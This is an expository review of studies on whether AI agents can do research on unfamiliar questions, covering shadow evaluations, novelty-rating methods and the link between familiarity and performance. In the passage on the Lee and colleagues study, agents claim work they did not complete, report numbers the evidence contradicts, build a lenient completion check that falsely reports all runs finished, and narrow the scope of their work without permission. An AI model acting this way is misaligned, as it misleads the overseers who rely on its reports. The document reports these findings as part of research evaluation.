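Changing an existing task usually takes less work than writing a new one. An evaluator can replace the data, add a requirement or forbid the usual method. For example, RExBench, one of the benchmarks in Kirgis and colleagues' survey, has agents implement 12 extensions that experts wrote for published AI papers.

How new an altered task is depends on whether the old solution still works. Suppose an evaluator changes the sycophancy assignment to use a different small model. The wording is new, but an agent can still apply the recipe from 2023. If the evaluator also forbids training on examples of non-sycophantic answers, the agent has to find another approach. An evaluator can check an alteration by running the published solution on the new version. If the solution scores nearly as well as before, the task is still at the "published solution" level.

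Forbidding the best-known method can also make a task harder, so a lower score does not prove that the agent was relying on memory. Evaluators would need to know how much worse people do under the same restriction.

### Questions from papers that are not yet public

Kirgis and colleagues developed what they call shadow evaluations. An agent gets the main research question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper on that question, with access to the whole web. The original authors then grade the agent's paper.

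The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, the Personas paper, is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when this happens, without knowing the correct answers for the new data.

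Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits and credits for graphics processors. The original authors wrote the questions, helped set the budgets and reviewed the papers as they would for a leading conference.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
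| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. For example, the Personas agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned.

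Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why the papers were still so poor, and identified five failure modes:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They relied on small, synthetic or hand-picked data sets and presented weak negative results as important findings.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but they mostly added caveats or made narrower claims.
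- They corrected details without ever restarting a failing project. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work.
- They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and the Personas agent stopped exploring after five hours although it had planned to spend 42.
- They gradually stopped following instructions. Both final papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

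The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent made one clear improvement by finding and using a real data set in which conditions had changed. But it spent all its model credits in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for larger experiments or writing. Its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues found no new contribution in the paper.

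### Whether newness caused the failures

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The quality of the first ideas suggests that the newness of the questions did not keep the agents from thinking of suitable directions.

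However, the questions may have been less new than their unpublished status suggests. The researchers' description of the TabPFN problem listed existing detection methods and features of the model a good detector might use, including its gradients (which show how small changes to the parameters would affect its output). The agent then tested signals based on some of these features, so its ideas may have resembled the researchers' partly because they had written the description. The starting ideas for both questions also built on published techniques, so an agent could have reached them by combining standard methods.

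The agents were sometimes right to drop an idea. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, wrote that in his own experience the signals the agent had tried do not work. He objected that the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal from inside the model could work. A better researcher might have rejected the same signals and kept looking for others.

This pattern fits the milder version of the familiarity view, in which agents manage the obvious first steps but struggle when these fail and they have to go further beyond the literature. But poor judgement about evidence would produce the same pattern even on a familiar question. Some of the failures, such as unspent credits and papers that were too long, have no clear connection to how new the task was.

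Like InnovationEval, the experiment has no equally hard but familiar question for comparison. If the same agent also relied on tiny data sets and refused to start over on such a question, newness would be an unlikely explanation for those failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app, but that project differed from the research questions in difficulty and ease of checking success, as well as in familiarity.

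### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues accept that two papers are a very small sample and may not represent AI research in general, and they plan to test more papers and newer models. They note that the failures were consistent across all five runs, including two early trials without extended reasoning, but five runs on two questions can show only that these failures recur on those questions. Models might do better on incremental research that needs less creativity.

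The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that both papers were clearly poor and that AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The team released the expert reviews so that others could judge them, but at the time withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question that was still unpublished. Outsiders could therefore fully check only one of the two cases. Blind grading by other experts would be a stronger check, although those experts would know less about the question.

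The core team's views could also have influenced the results. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human help. To limit this bias, the team worked with people who held other views and recorded the expectations of twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which proved too pessimistic.

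A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objected that the experiment tests the agent software as much as the model, because the software affects how an agent plans, manages its budget and decides when to stop. A bug in OpenClaw strengthened this objection. The team had to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the run with fewer restarts had the same problems, as did the run with Codex. They also had Claude Fable 5 redesign the OpenClaw setup after the early trials, with little success. These replies make a simple software fault less likely to be the main cause, but much better software might still help.

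Six days is also much less than the months the original authors spent. The team responds that the agents left money and time unused, and that the reviewers mainly criticised the choice of experiments, not their number. This is a good reply for the two main runs but a weaker one for the Codex run, which ran out of credits.

Shadow evaluations also take a lot of work to repeat. Each needs days of expert reviewing and willing authors with a suitable unpublished paper, and the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. Evaluators also need new questions as the papers are published. The Personas paper is now public, so later models may train on its answer.

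### Follow-up studies that nobody has done

In a shadow evaluation, the original authors already have an answer. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses research directions that nobody had published on, as far as the scientists who proposed them knew. Ten scientists, most of whom have worked at US national laboratories, suggested 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One direction is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its results fail. All the work can be done on a computer.

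There was no correct answer to grade the work against, so each scientist stated in advance what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed instructions and grading questions from these statements, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. The agents knew all the conditions for success and had the original paper, its code and data, open internet access and no time limit.

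A submission had to meet three conditions: integrity, meaning its claims matched the code and experiment records; completeness, meaning it included all the requested files and sections; and sufficiency, meaning the work met the scientist's criteria for success. To meet each condition, it had to pass every grading question under that condition.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, which took about 1,943 hours. None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not completed.

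The all-or-nothing grading accounts for part of this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a submission must pass 40 questions and has an independent 95% chance on each. It would pass all 40 only about 13% of the time. In the actual test, 128 submissions lacked required files or records, and the missing item could be as minor as a timestamped plan. A looser standard shows more differences between agents. Twelve submissions, four of them by GPT-6 Astra, passed at least 90% of the questions about the scientist's criteria for success.

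Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 follow-ups, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating when they read the same model's logs and code. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for hidden or misrepresented results that made a paper more convincing, while Lee and colleagues counted any serious mismatch between a paper and its records, whether or not it had that effect. These definitions probably explain much of the difference in results, although the tasks and agent software differed too.

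GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own. Any bias in its own favour could affect the ranking of the agents but could not explain why every submission failed. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues had the scientists review papers by three of the other agents. GPT-6 Astra's grades agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The grading questions covered 94% of their criticisms about broader weaknesses, and the grades agreed with 83% of those. Because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it does not show how often GPT-6 Astra failed work that a scientist would have accepted.

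Lee and colleagues then read the records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program meant to run them. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished. In 34 attempts, the agent recognised it had missed a requirement but went on without fixing it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

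An agent could make any of these mistakes on a familiar problem. The benchmark includes follow-ups to eight papers from 2024 or earlier and seven from 2026. Comparing the two groups might have shown whether agents do better when they have had longer to learn about the original work, but no submission in either group met all the conditions, so the main score cannot show a difference.

Lee and colleagues have released the tasks and the agents' attempts, so future models may train on both. The release does not include a correct answer, whereas the publication of the Personas paper put one online. A later model could still learn from the grading questions and from 135 failed attempts, so a higher score would be weaker evidence that it can handle a new problem.

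## Rating how new a task or an idea is

A task can be created after a model's training cutoff, or kept secret, and still require only standard methods. So evaluators need a rating to compare how unfamiliar tasks are. Most existing ratings are for ideas, because developers of idea-generating systems want to discard proposals that repeat earlier work. These ratings come from distances between texts, language models acting as judges, or human experts.

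### Distance between texts

The approach that needs the fewest resources uses embeddings. A program computes an embedding for the idea and for every paper in a large database, then measures the distance from the idea to the few papers nearest to it. The usual measure, cosine distance, is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The simplest novelty score is the average of these distances. But papers resemble one another more in some fields than in others, so a distance that is large in one field may be ordinary in another.

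Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, propose a score called Relative Neighbor Density (RND), which compares an idea's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The program finds the idea's P nearest papers. For the idea and for each of those papers, it then computes the neighbour density (ND), which is the average distance to the Q nearest papers:

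ND(v) = (1/Q) × Σ d(v, vₖ)

Despite the name, a higher ND means a sparser area. The score is the percentage of the P neighbours whose ND is no higher than the idea's:

RND = 100 × (neighbours with ND ≤ the idea's ND) / P

In an invented example with P = 4 and Q = 2, an idea's two nearest papers are at distances of 0.20 and 0.24, so its ND is 0.22. Its four nearest papers have NDs of 0.10, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.30. Three of the four are no higher than 0.22, so the idea scores 75. A second idea, from a field whose papers are more varied, also has an ND of 0.22, but its four nearest papers have NDs of 0.20, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.31. It scores only 25, although average distance alone would rate the two ideas equally.

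To test the method without expert labels, Wang and colleagues treated recent papers from NeurIPS and the journal *Nature Medicine* as novel, and the most-cited older papers from the same two sources as no longer novel. With P = 100 and Q = 50, RND had an AUC of 0.82 for computer science and 0.77 for medicine. Plain distance scored slightly higher in computer science (0.86). But when the novel papers came from medicine and the others from computer science, plain distance fell to 0.36, worse than guessing, while RND scored 0.80.

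These labels probably make the test too easy. A highly cited paper has attracted many follow-ups, so it sits in a crowded area, which RND detects. But an idea copied from an obscure paper may have few close neighbours and so get a high score.

### Language models as judges

An evaluator can instead give a language model the idea, a rubric and perhaps some related papers, and ask it for a grade. Chen and colleagues filtered out conventional proposals this way.

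In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested such judges on RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They converted the reviewers' novelty scores into grades from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each grade and gives all five grades equal weight. The best of the seven models, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100. No model correctly identified any idea graded 1, and the models mostly answered 3 or 4.

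The best models' grades were off by 0.93 points on average. Based on the distribution of grades in the test set, a judge that answered 3 every time would have done slightly better, with an average error of 0.86. The models' written reasons were much better than their grades, and covered roughly 85% to 90% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known.

Later methods have improved the grades somewhat. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) extracts a model's apparent belief about novelty from its internal states as it reasons, and reports an average improvement of 22.3% over strong baselines. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, reached similar accuracy by averaging several current models' written grades and using reviewers' examples to learn how to adjust them. That method's macro-F1 was still low, at 24.3.

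A judge's verdict can also depend heavily on how the evaluator words the question. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Hebrew University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), asked six models to pick the more novel idea from each of a set of pairs. One idea in each pair came from an ICLR 2026 paper whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the other in a single attempt.

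One version of the prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the ideas novel and the other not. Another version left this out and only asked which idea was novel. For GPT-5.4, the omission changed the verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. The labels assume that the generated ideas are less novel than top conference papers. Even if that assumption is wrong, the judge's verdicts are unstable, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

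The obvious remedies helped little. Supplying related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. The papers could also mislead a judge, as when one model correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then dismissed it after seeing separate papers on each concept. Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much. Some judges performed well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 92.5 when it assessed the reviewers' favourites and the generated ideas one at a time. But these ideas came from opposite extremes, and a prompt that helped one model often made another do worse.

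### Judges do better with a narrow comparison

Judges seem more reliable when they have a small, explicit set of earlier work to compare against. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied agents on ten machine-learning competitions. They divided each run into episodes, each starting with a new plan and ending with a valid submission. Three trained annotators rated 300 episodes from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational) by how much the approach differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. For example, changing a learning rate counted as routine, while switching from one model to a cross-validated combination of several counted as exploratory.

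The paper then compared automated measures with the human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the episodes in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Automated measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Distance to the nearest earlier episode | 0.64 |
| Average distance to all earlier episodes | 0.50 |
| Share of concepts not seen in earlier episodes | 0.51 |

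Removing the examples, the rules for borderline cases or the step-by-step procedure from the judge's prompt only lowered its correlation to between 0.68 and 0.71. This judge was far more stable than those in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, probably because GPT-5 was given everything it needed, whereas a judge of a new research idea has to compare it with a whole literature. The two studies also changed their prompts in different ways, so the difference in stability may be smaller than it looks.

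How well models recognize new research questions also depends on whether they are asked for a probability or a grade. Zyskind took 40 questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts of each (the task or setting, the method, the outcome or the study design) to make 40 open ones. Six current models saw four papers on the same topic, but not the paper with the answer. Their estimates of the probability that someone had already studied the question separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. Their novelty grades had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

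When a researcher simply asks whether a question has been studied, models often don't state their judgment clearly. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, GPT-6 Astra judged 98% to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no. It said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, and otherwise mostly described related work as having already covered much of the question. Evaluators should therefore ask narrow questions about what specific papers cover rather than rely on a model's general opinion about novelty.

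### Human experts

Researchers usually treat expert judgment as the standard for checking automated ratings, but experts often disagree. To build RINoBench, Schopf and Färber started with 6,410 conference submissions and dropped those whose novelty scores differed by more than a point, either between reviewers or between technical and empirical novelty. This removed about 45% of the submissions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to rate.

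Experts can more easily decide whether two ideas are similar than explain why one is more novel, according to *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025). Careful comparison is still slow. A computer science professor took about five hours to check 30 of the pairs in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. The professor preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ones novel.

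The largest study of expert ratings is Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses to explain it. They then invited each preprint's authors to rate five hypotheses about its puzzle for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The 6,749 scientists who took part produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

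No language-model judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of these qualities. The judges rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. Two of the judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* similarly found that judges consistently gave high novelty ratings to research questions written by models. Older measures based on word sequences, embeddings or token probabilities did little better than chance at choosing which of two hypotheses a scientist had called more novel.

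Training on the scientists' own ratings helped. After this training, a model with 14 billion parameters chose correctly for 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social-science pairs. Bao and colleagues calculated from 26,731 conference submissions that independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. This is only a rough benchmark because those reviewers compared whole papers, not the novelty of hypotheses. The study also has limits. The scientists knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and the judges were models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each hypothesis also came from the rater's own line of work, so the ratings partly reflect what that person had already considered.

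Even a sound novelty rating may not predict whether an idea works. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a study in which more than 100 language-processing researchers rated AI ideas as more novel than experts' ideas but less feasible. After researchers carried out both kinds of idea in a follow-up, the AI ideas scored significantly lower.

### Separating performance from novelty

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, score an agent's result and its method separately. Performance gain, G, is how much a solution *s* improves on the best known one:

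G(s) = V(s) − V(best known solution)

V is the score on the task. Novelty, N, is the distance from the most similar known solution:

N(s) = C(s) × min D(s, h)

Here *h* ranges over the known solutions, and C(s) is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if not, so invalid work gets no credit for novelty. To measure D, a language model summarises both solutions and rates how much their methods differ on six dimensions, each from 0 to 4. The evaluators average the six ratings and rescale the average to a range of 0 to 100. A novelty score of 25 therefore means the method differs from the closest known one by an average of one point per dimension.

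A solution with high gain and high novelty is a breakthrough. One with high gain and low novelty refines existing methods, and one with high novelty and a gain near zero reaches a known level of performance in a new way. Zhang and colleagues count a very unusual solution that performs badly as unsuccessful exploration.

Their results show why they need this last category. They tested three agent frameworks running the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 on ten tasks, and no agent beat the best human solution. On a cell image classification task, one agent had a novelty score of 83 but fell 99.67 points short of the best score of 99.76. The same agent had a novelty score of only 25 when packing circles into a square, but came within 0.008 of the record of 2.635.

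The distance measure agreed fairly well with human raters in a small check. On eight sets of programs, the model gave different algorithms an average distance of 15.6, and the raters gave them 16.7. For superficial rewrites, the model's average was 1.0 and the raters' was 0. Measured novelty also depends on how many solutions the evaluators collected, which was between one and seven per task. An agent that used a well-known method missing from the list would look original.

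Bhushan and colleagues used 877 to 3,747 human solutions per competition and found a similar gap between novelty and success. On their novelty scale from 0 to 4, an agent running on GPT-5 averaged 1.42 and human gold medallists averaged 0.74, but only about 21% of the agent's runs performed well enough to earn any medal. As a check, they also scored solutions written for an entirely different competition, and these irrelevant solutions had the highest average of the three groups, at 2.39.

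### From new ideas to unfamiliar tasks

Almost all of these methods rate the output of a model or a researcher by comparing it with published work. The familiarity view instead concerns how far a task is from one model's training corpus. InnoGym does classify tasks as solved, improvable or exploratory, but it bases this on what people have achieved. Circle packing therefore counts as improvable for every model, whether or not that model's training data included the best solutions.

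Ideas that were more novel when they appeared may be more familiar to current models, because original papers tend to attract attention. When Zyskind tested six current models on a sample of RINoBench ideas without papers or web access, a recognition check flagged 72% of the ideas with the highest novelty grade and 33% of those with the lowest. An evaluator who used the reviewers' grades to measure task novelty would therefore label many of the most familiar ideas as the newest.

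The published literature is also a poor substitute for a training corpus. The corpus may include code, forum posts and purpose-written exercises that a search of papers would miss, and it excludes papers published after the cutoff. Bao and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding papers from arXiv, a preprint server whose full text is common in training data, to make models less likely to repeat published hypotheses from memory.

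RND could in principle use a model's training corpus as its database, at least for open models such as Olmo 3. But it would still measure how crowded an area is. A model may need to have seen only one copy of a solution, so for a task, the distance to the closest useful text matters more than the average distance to fifty texts.

### A sketch of a task rubric

Evaluators need to state which corpus they are comparing a task against when they rate how new it is. For an open model, this can be the training data. For a closed model, they can search public papers, code and tutorials from before the training cutoff, and also ask the model, without giving it web access or papers, which work answers the question. If the model names the right paper, the solution is familiar to it regardless of what the search found. The solution may still have been in the training data even if the model doesn't name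 the paper.

The problem, the solution and the method also need separate novelty scores. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) rates the novelty of an idea's problem and method separately, with a written description for each grade. The sketch below adapts that approach to tasks and borrows from Zyskind's scale for how much of a question a paper covers.

| Score | Problem | Solution | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
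| 0 | The corpus contains the same problem, in any wording | A solution in the corpus works unchanged | Every technique needed is routine for this problem |
| 1 | One core part differs | A solution works after changes to its data or settings | The techniques are routine for similar problems |
| 2 | Several core parts differ | A solution supplies only part of what the task needs | The techniques exist, but only in distant fields or in no known combination |
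| 3 | Only the general topic is the same | No solution in the corpus is known to help | At least one necessary technique does not exist in the corpus |

Two tasks can show how this would work for Claude Opus 4.8, whose training cutoff is January 2026. One is the sycophancy assignment from Chen and colleagues. The other is a question that Zyskind took from a paper with no public version before July 2026: does a handful of someone's past decisions help a language model predict which personal information they will share in a conversation? The closest paper that GPT-6 Sol cited on this question tested other privacy settings and used much more history about each user. The scores below are illustrative, and a real rating would need a fuller search.

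| | Reduce sycophancy in a small model | Predict what people will share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1: earlier work set the same problem for other models | 2: the closest paper differs in several core parts |
| Solution | 1: the 2023 recipe applies, but needs new data and tuning | 2: earlier work on simulating users' choices covers only part of the question |
| Method | 0: training on examples of better answers is routine here | 1: giving a model past examples and comparing its accuracy with and without them is routine elsewhere |

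The privacy question is clearly newer in its problem and solution, but only slightly newer in its method. Good results on it would show that an agent can apply standard methods to a question nobody had answered. They would be weaker evidence about scalable oversight, which has a very different set of scores. Its problem would score 0, because researchers have discussed it at length, while its solution would score 3. Nobody can give its method a firm score until someone finds a solution. Averaging the three scores would hide these differences, so evaluators should report each score separately.

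At least two people who know the subfield should score each task independently before any agent attempts it. Evaluators can then report a measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three annotators in the competition study reached 0.72 with a worked example for each grade. Their job was easier, though, because they only compared attempts within one run. To calibrate the raters, evaluators could include tasks with known differences, made by changing one or two core parts of a published question, as Zyskind did.

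Evaluators should also check that the rating predicts performance among tasks of similar difficulty, such as tasks that take human experts about the same time. If it does not, either familiarity has little effect on performance or the rubric fails to measure familiarity. Existing studies that compare novelty scores with performance rate the novelty of outputs rather than tasks, and their results conflict. Across six models, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model tried changing new settings and how much it improved a training program, but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.063). Bhushan and colleagues found almost no relation between changes in the novelty of an agent's output from one attempt to the next and changes in its performance score.

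A benchmark would need many tasks for a weaker correlation to be statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 with eight tasks, but only about 0.28 with 50.

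## Whether performance falls as tasks get less familiar

The familiarity view predicts that agents do worse on tasks that less closely resemble their training corpus. Very few researchers have rated research tasks for familiarity and then compared agents' scores on them. Most of the evidence comes from short problems, because researchers can change one feature of a short problem at a time, or count how often its terms occur in the corpus.

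### Rare terms and altered rules before 2025

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public pretraining text. They counted how often each number occurred in that text, then tested the model on addition, multiplication and unit conversion. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. The model was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. The two are about equally hard to do by hand, so difficulty can explain little of that gap.

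Knowledge of facts followed the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had an accuracy of about 25% on questions with ten relevant documents and over 55% on questions with ten thousand. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model without some of them, and it did worse on the matching questions.

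Other researchers altered the rules of a task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100, and on chess with the knights and bishops swapped in the starting position. GPT-4 was almost perfect at ordinary two-digit addition and much worse in base 9. Short check questions suggested it had mostly understood the changed rules. It still did better than guessing on most altered tasks, so it had learned something more general than how to do the usual versions.

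In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding steps are identical in both cases.

None of these experiments shows what kind of training text helps. To investigate this, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The most influential documents often contained the answer for factual questions, but rarely for simple mathematics problems. Documents that helped with one mathematics problem tended to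 help with others of the same type, typically by showing the procedure in a formula or code.

This is a reason to rate a research task's method separately from its wording and topic, since a question nobody has asked before may need only a well-documented procedure.

### The same tests on newer models

Training models to reason with reinforcement learning has weakened these effects but not removed them. In late 2024, McCoy's group repeated the cipher test on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Accuracy was far higher overall but still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely.

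In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered each of 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One version could still be solved by the original method, while the other looked almost the same but needed a different method. Scores fell much more on the second kind, by 16 percentage points for o1-mini and 13 for a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model. In some failures, the model applied the original method even though it no longer worked. The drop therefore depended much more on whether the known method still applied than on whether the wording was new. But many of the second versions were also harder by design.

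A 2025 dispute over puzzles shows how easily a task's difficulty can be mistaken for unfamiliarity. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. The paper suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. However, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. One short rule generates every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while in a river crossing the solver must search for moves that break no constraint. Critics also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution.

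New competition problems give a cleaner comparison over time, since no model can have been trained on them. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that the best model earned about a quarter of the points and all the others less than 5%, although several did well in competitions that require only a numerical answer. Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is at least as hard. The July problems were just as new as the March ones, so the better results probably came from changes in the models' skill at writing full proofs and in the computing power the companies used for each problem.

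The 2026 evidence on research tasks is more limited and mixed. Having seen the published papers seemed to make no difference in IdeaTaste but probably helped GPT-6 Astra in InnovationEval.

### Holding difficulty fixed

Unfamiliar problems are often hard for people too. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour and 40% of those that take eight hours, and that familiarity makes no difference at all. An evaluator with invented sets of 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar tasks could get these results:

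| Time a skilled person needs | Familiar tasks solved | Unfamiliar tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Eight hours | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All tasks | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

The agent's raw score is 24 percentage points lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, entirely because the unfamiliar set has a larger share of long tasks. Among tasks that take people equally long, the agent does no worse on the unfamiliar ones.

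For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems that matched the public benchmark GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Some model families scored several points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

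In Kandpal's study of trivia, models did worst on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while people who could consult the relevant Wikipedia article did best on those questions. This is some of the clearest evidence that familiarity affects performance separately from difficulty, but it concerns recalling facts, which is a small part of research.

Matching on human time is harder for research tasks, because familiarity also makes people faster. An expert may reduce sycophancy in an afternoon by following the 2023 recipe. If an unfamiliar task also takes the expert an afternoon, it would probably be the easier of the two if both were equally familiar, so treating them as equally difficult would hide part of the effect of familiarity. Evaluators should time people who know the field but have not seen the solution to either task.

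The time a task takes a human also measures only one kind of difficulty. When models from 2025 had to operate a computer by looking at its screen, they could handle only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter, in human working time, than the software tasks they could handle. The main reason was apparently poor perception, which a novelty rating would not have measured.

A better design keeps the tasks the same and changes the model. An evaluator could collect research tasks whose solutions were published after an older model's training cutoff but before a newer one's, along with equally hard tasks whose solutions are still unpublished. Suppose the older model solves 40% of both groups, while the newer one solves 70% of the published tasks and 55% of the unpublished ones. The 15-point gain on the unpublished tasks reflects general improvement. The gain on the published tasks is 30 points, and the extra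 15 are a rough estimate of how much exposure to the solutions helped.

Researchers with access to an open model could test this even more directly by training two copies that differ only in whether the corpus includes the solutions, as Kandpal's group did for facts. The obstacle is too few tasks. An evaluator needs about 170 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even a simple difference between success rates of 60% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. ResearchGym has five, and the follow-up studies by Lee and colleagues number 15.

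### Navier–Stokes and the work it built on

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. No corpus could have contained these proofs, so the results refute the strict version of the familiarity view, which holds that agents fail whenever the published solution is missing. The results are weaker evidence about the milder version until we know how far the methods went beyond earlier work.

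The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it had been an open question for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where quantities such as speed become infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model and directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found such a singularity in September. The proof covers fluids under a smooth outside force.

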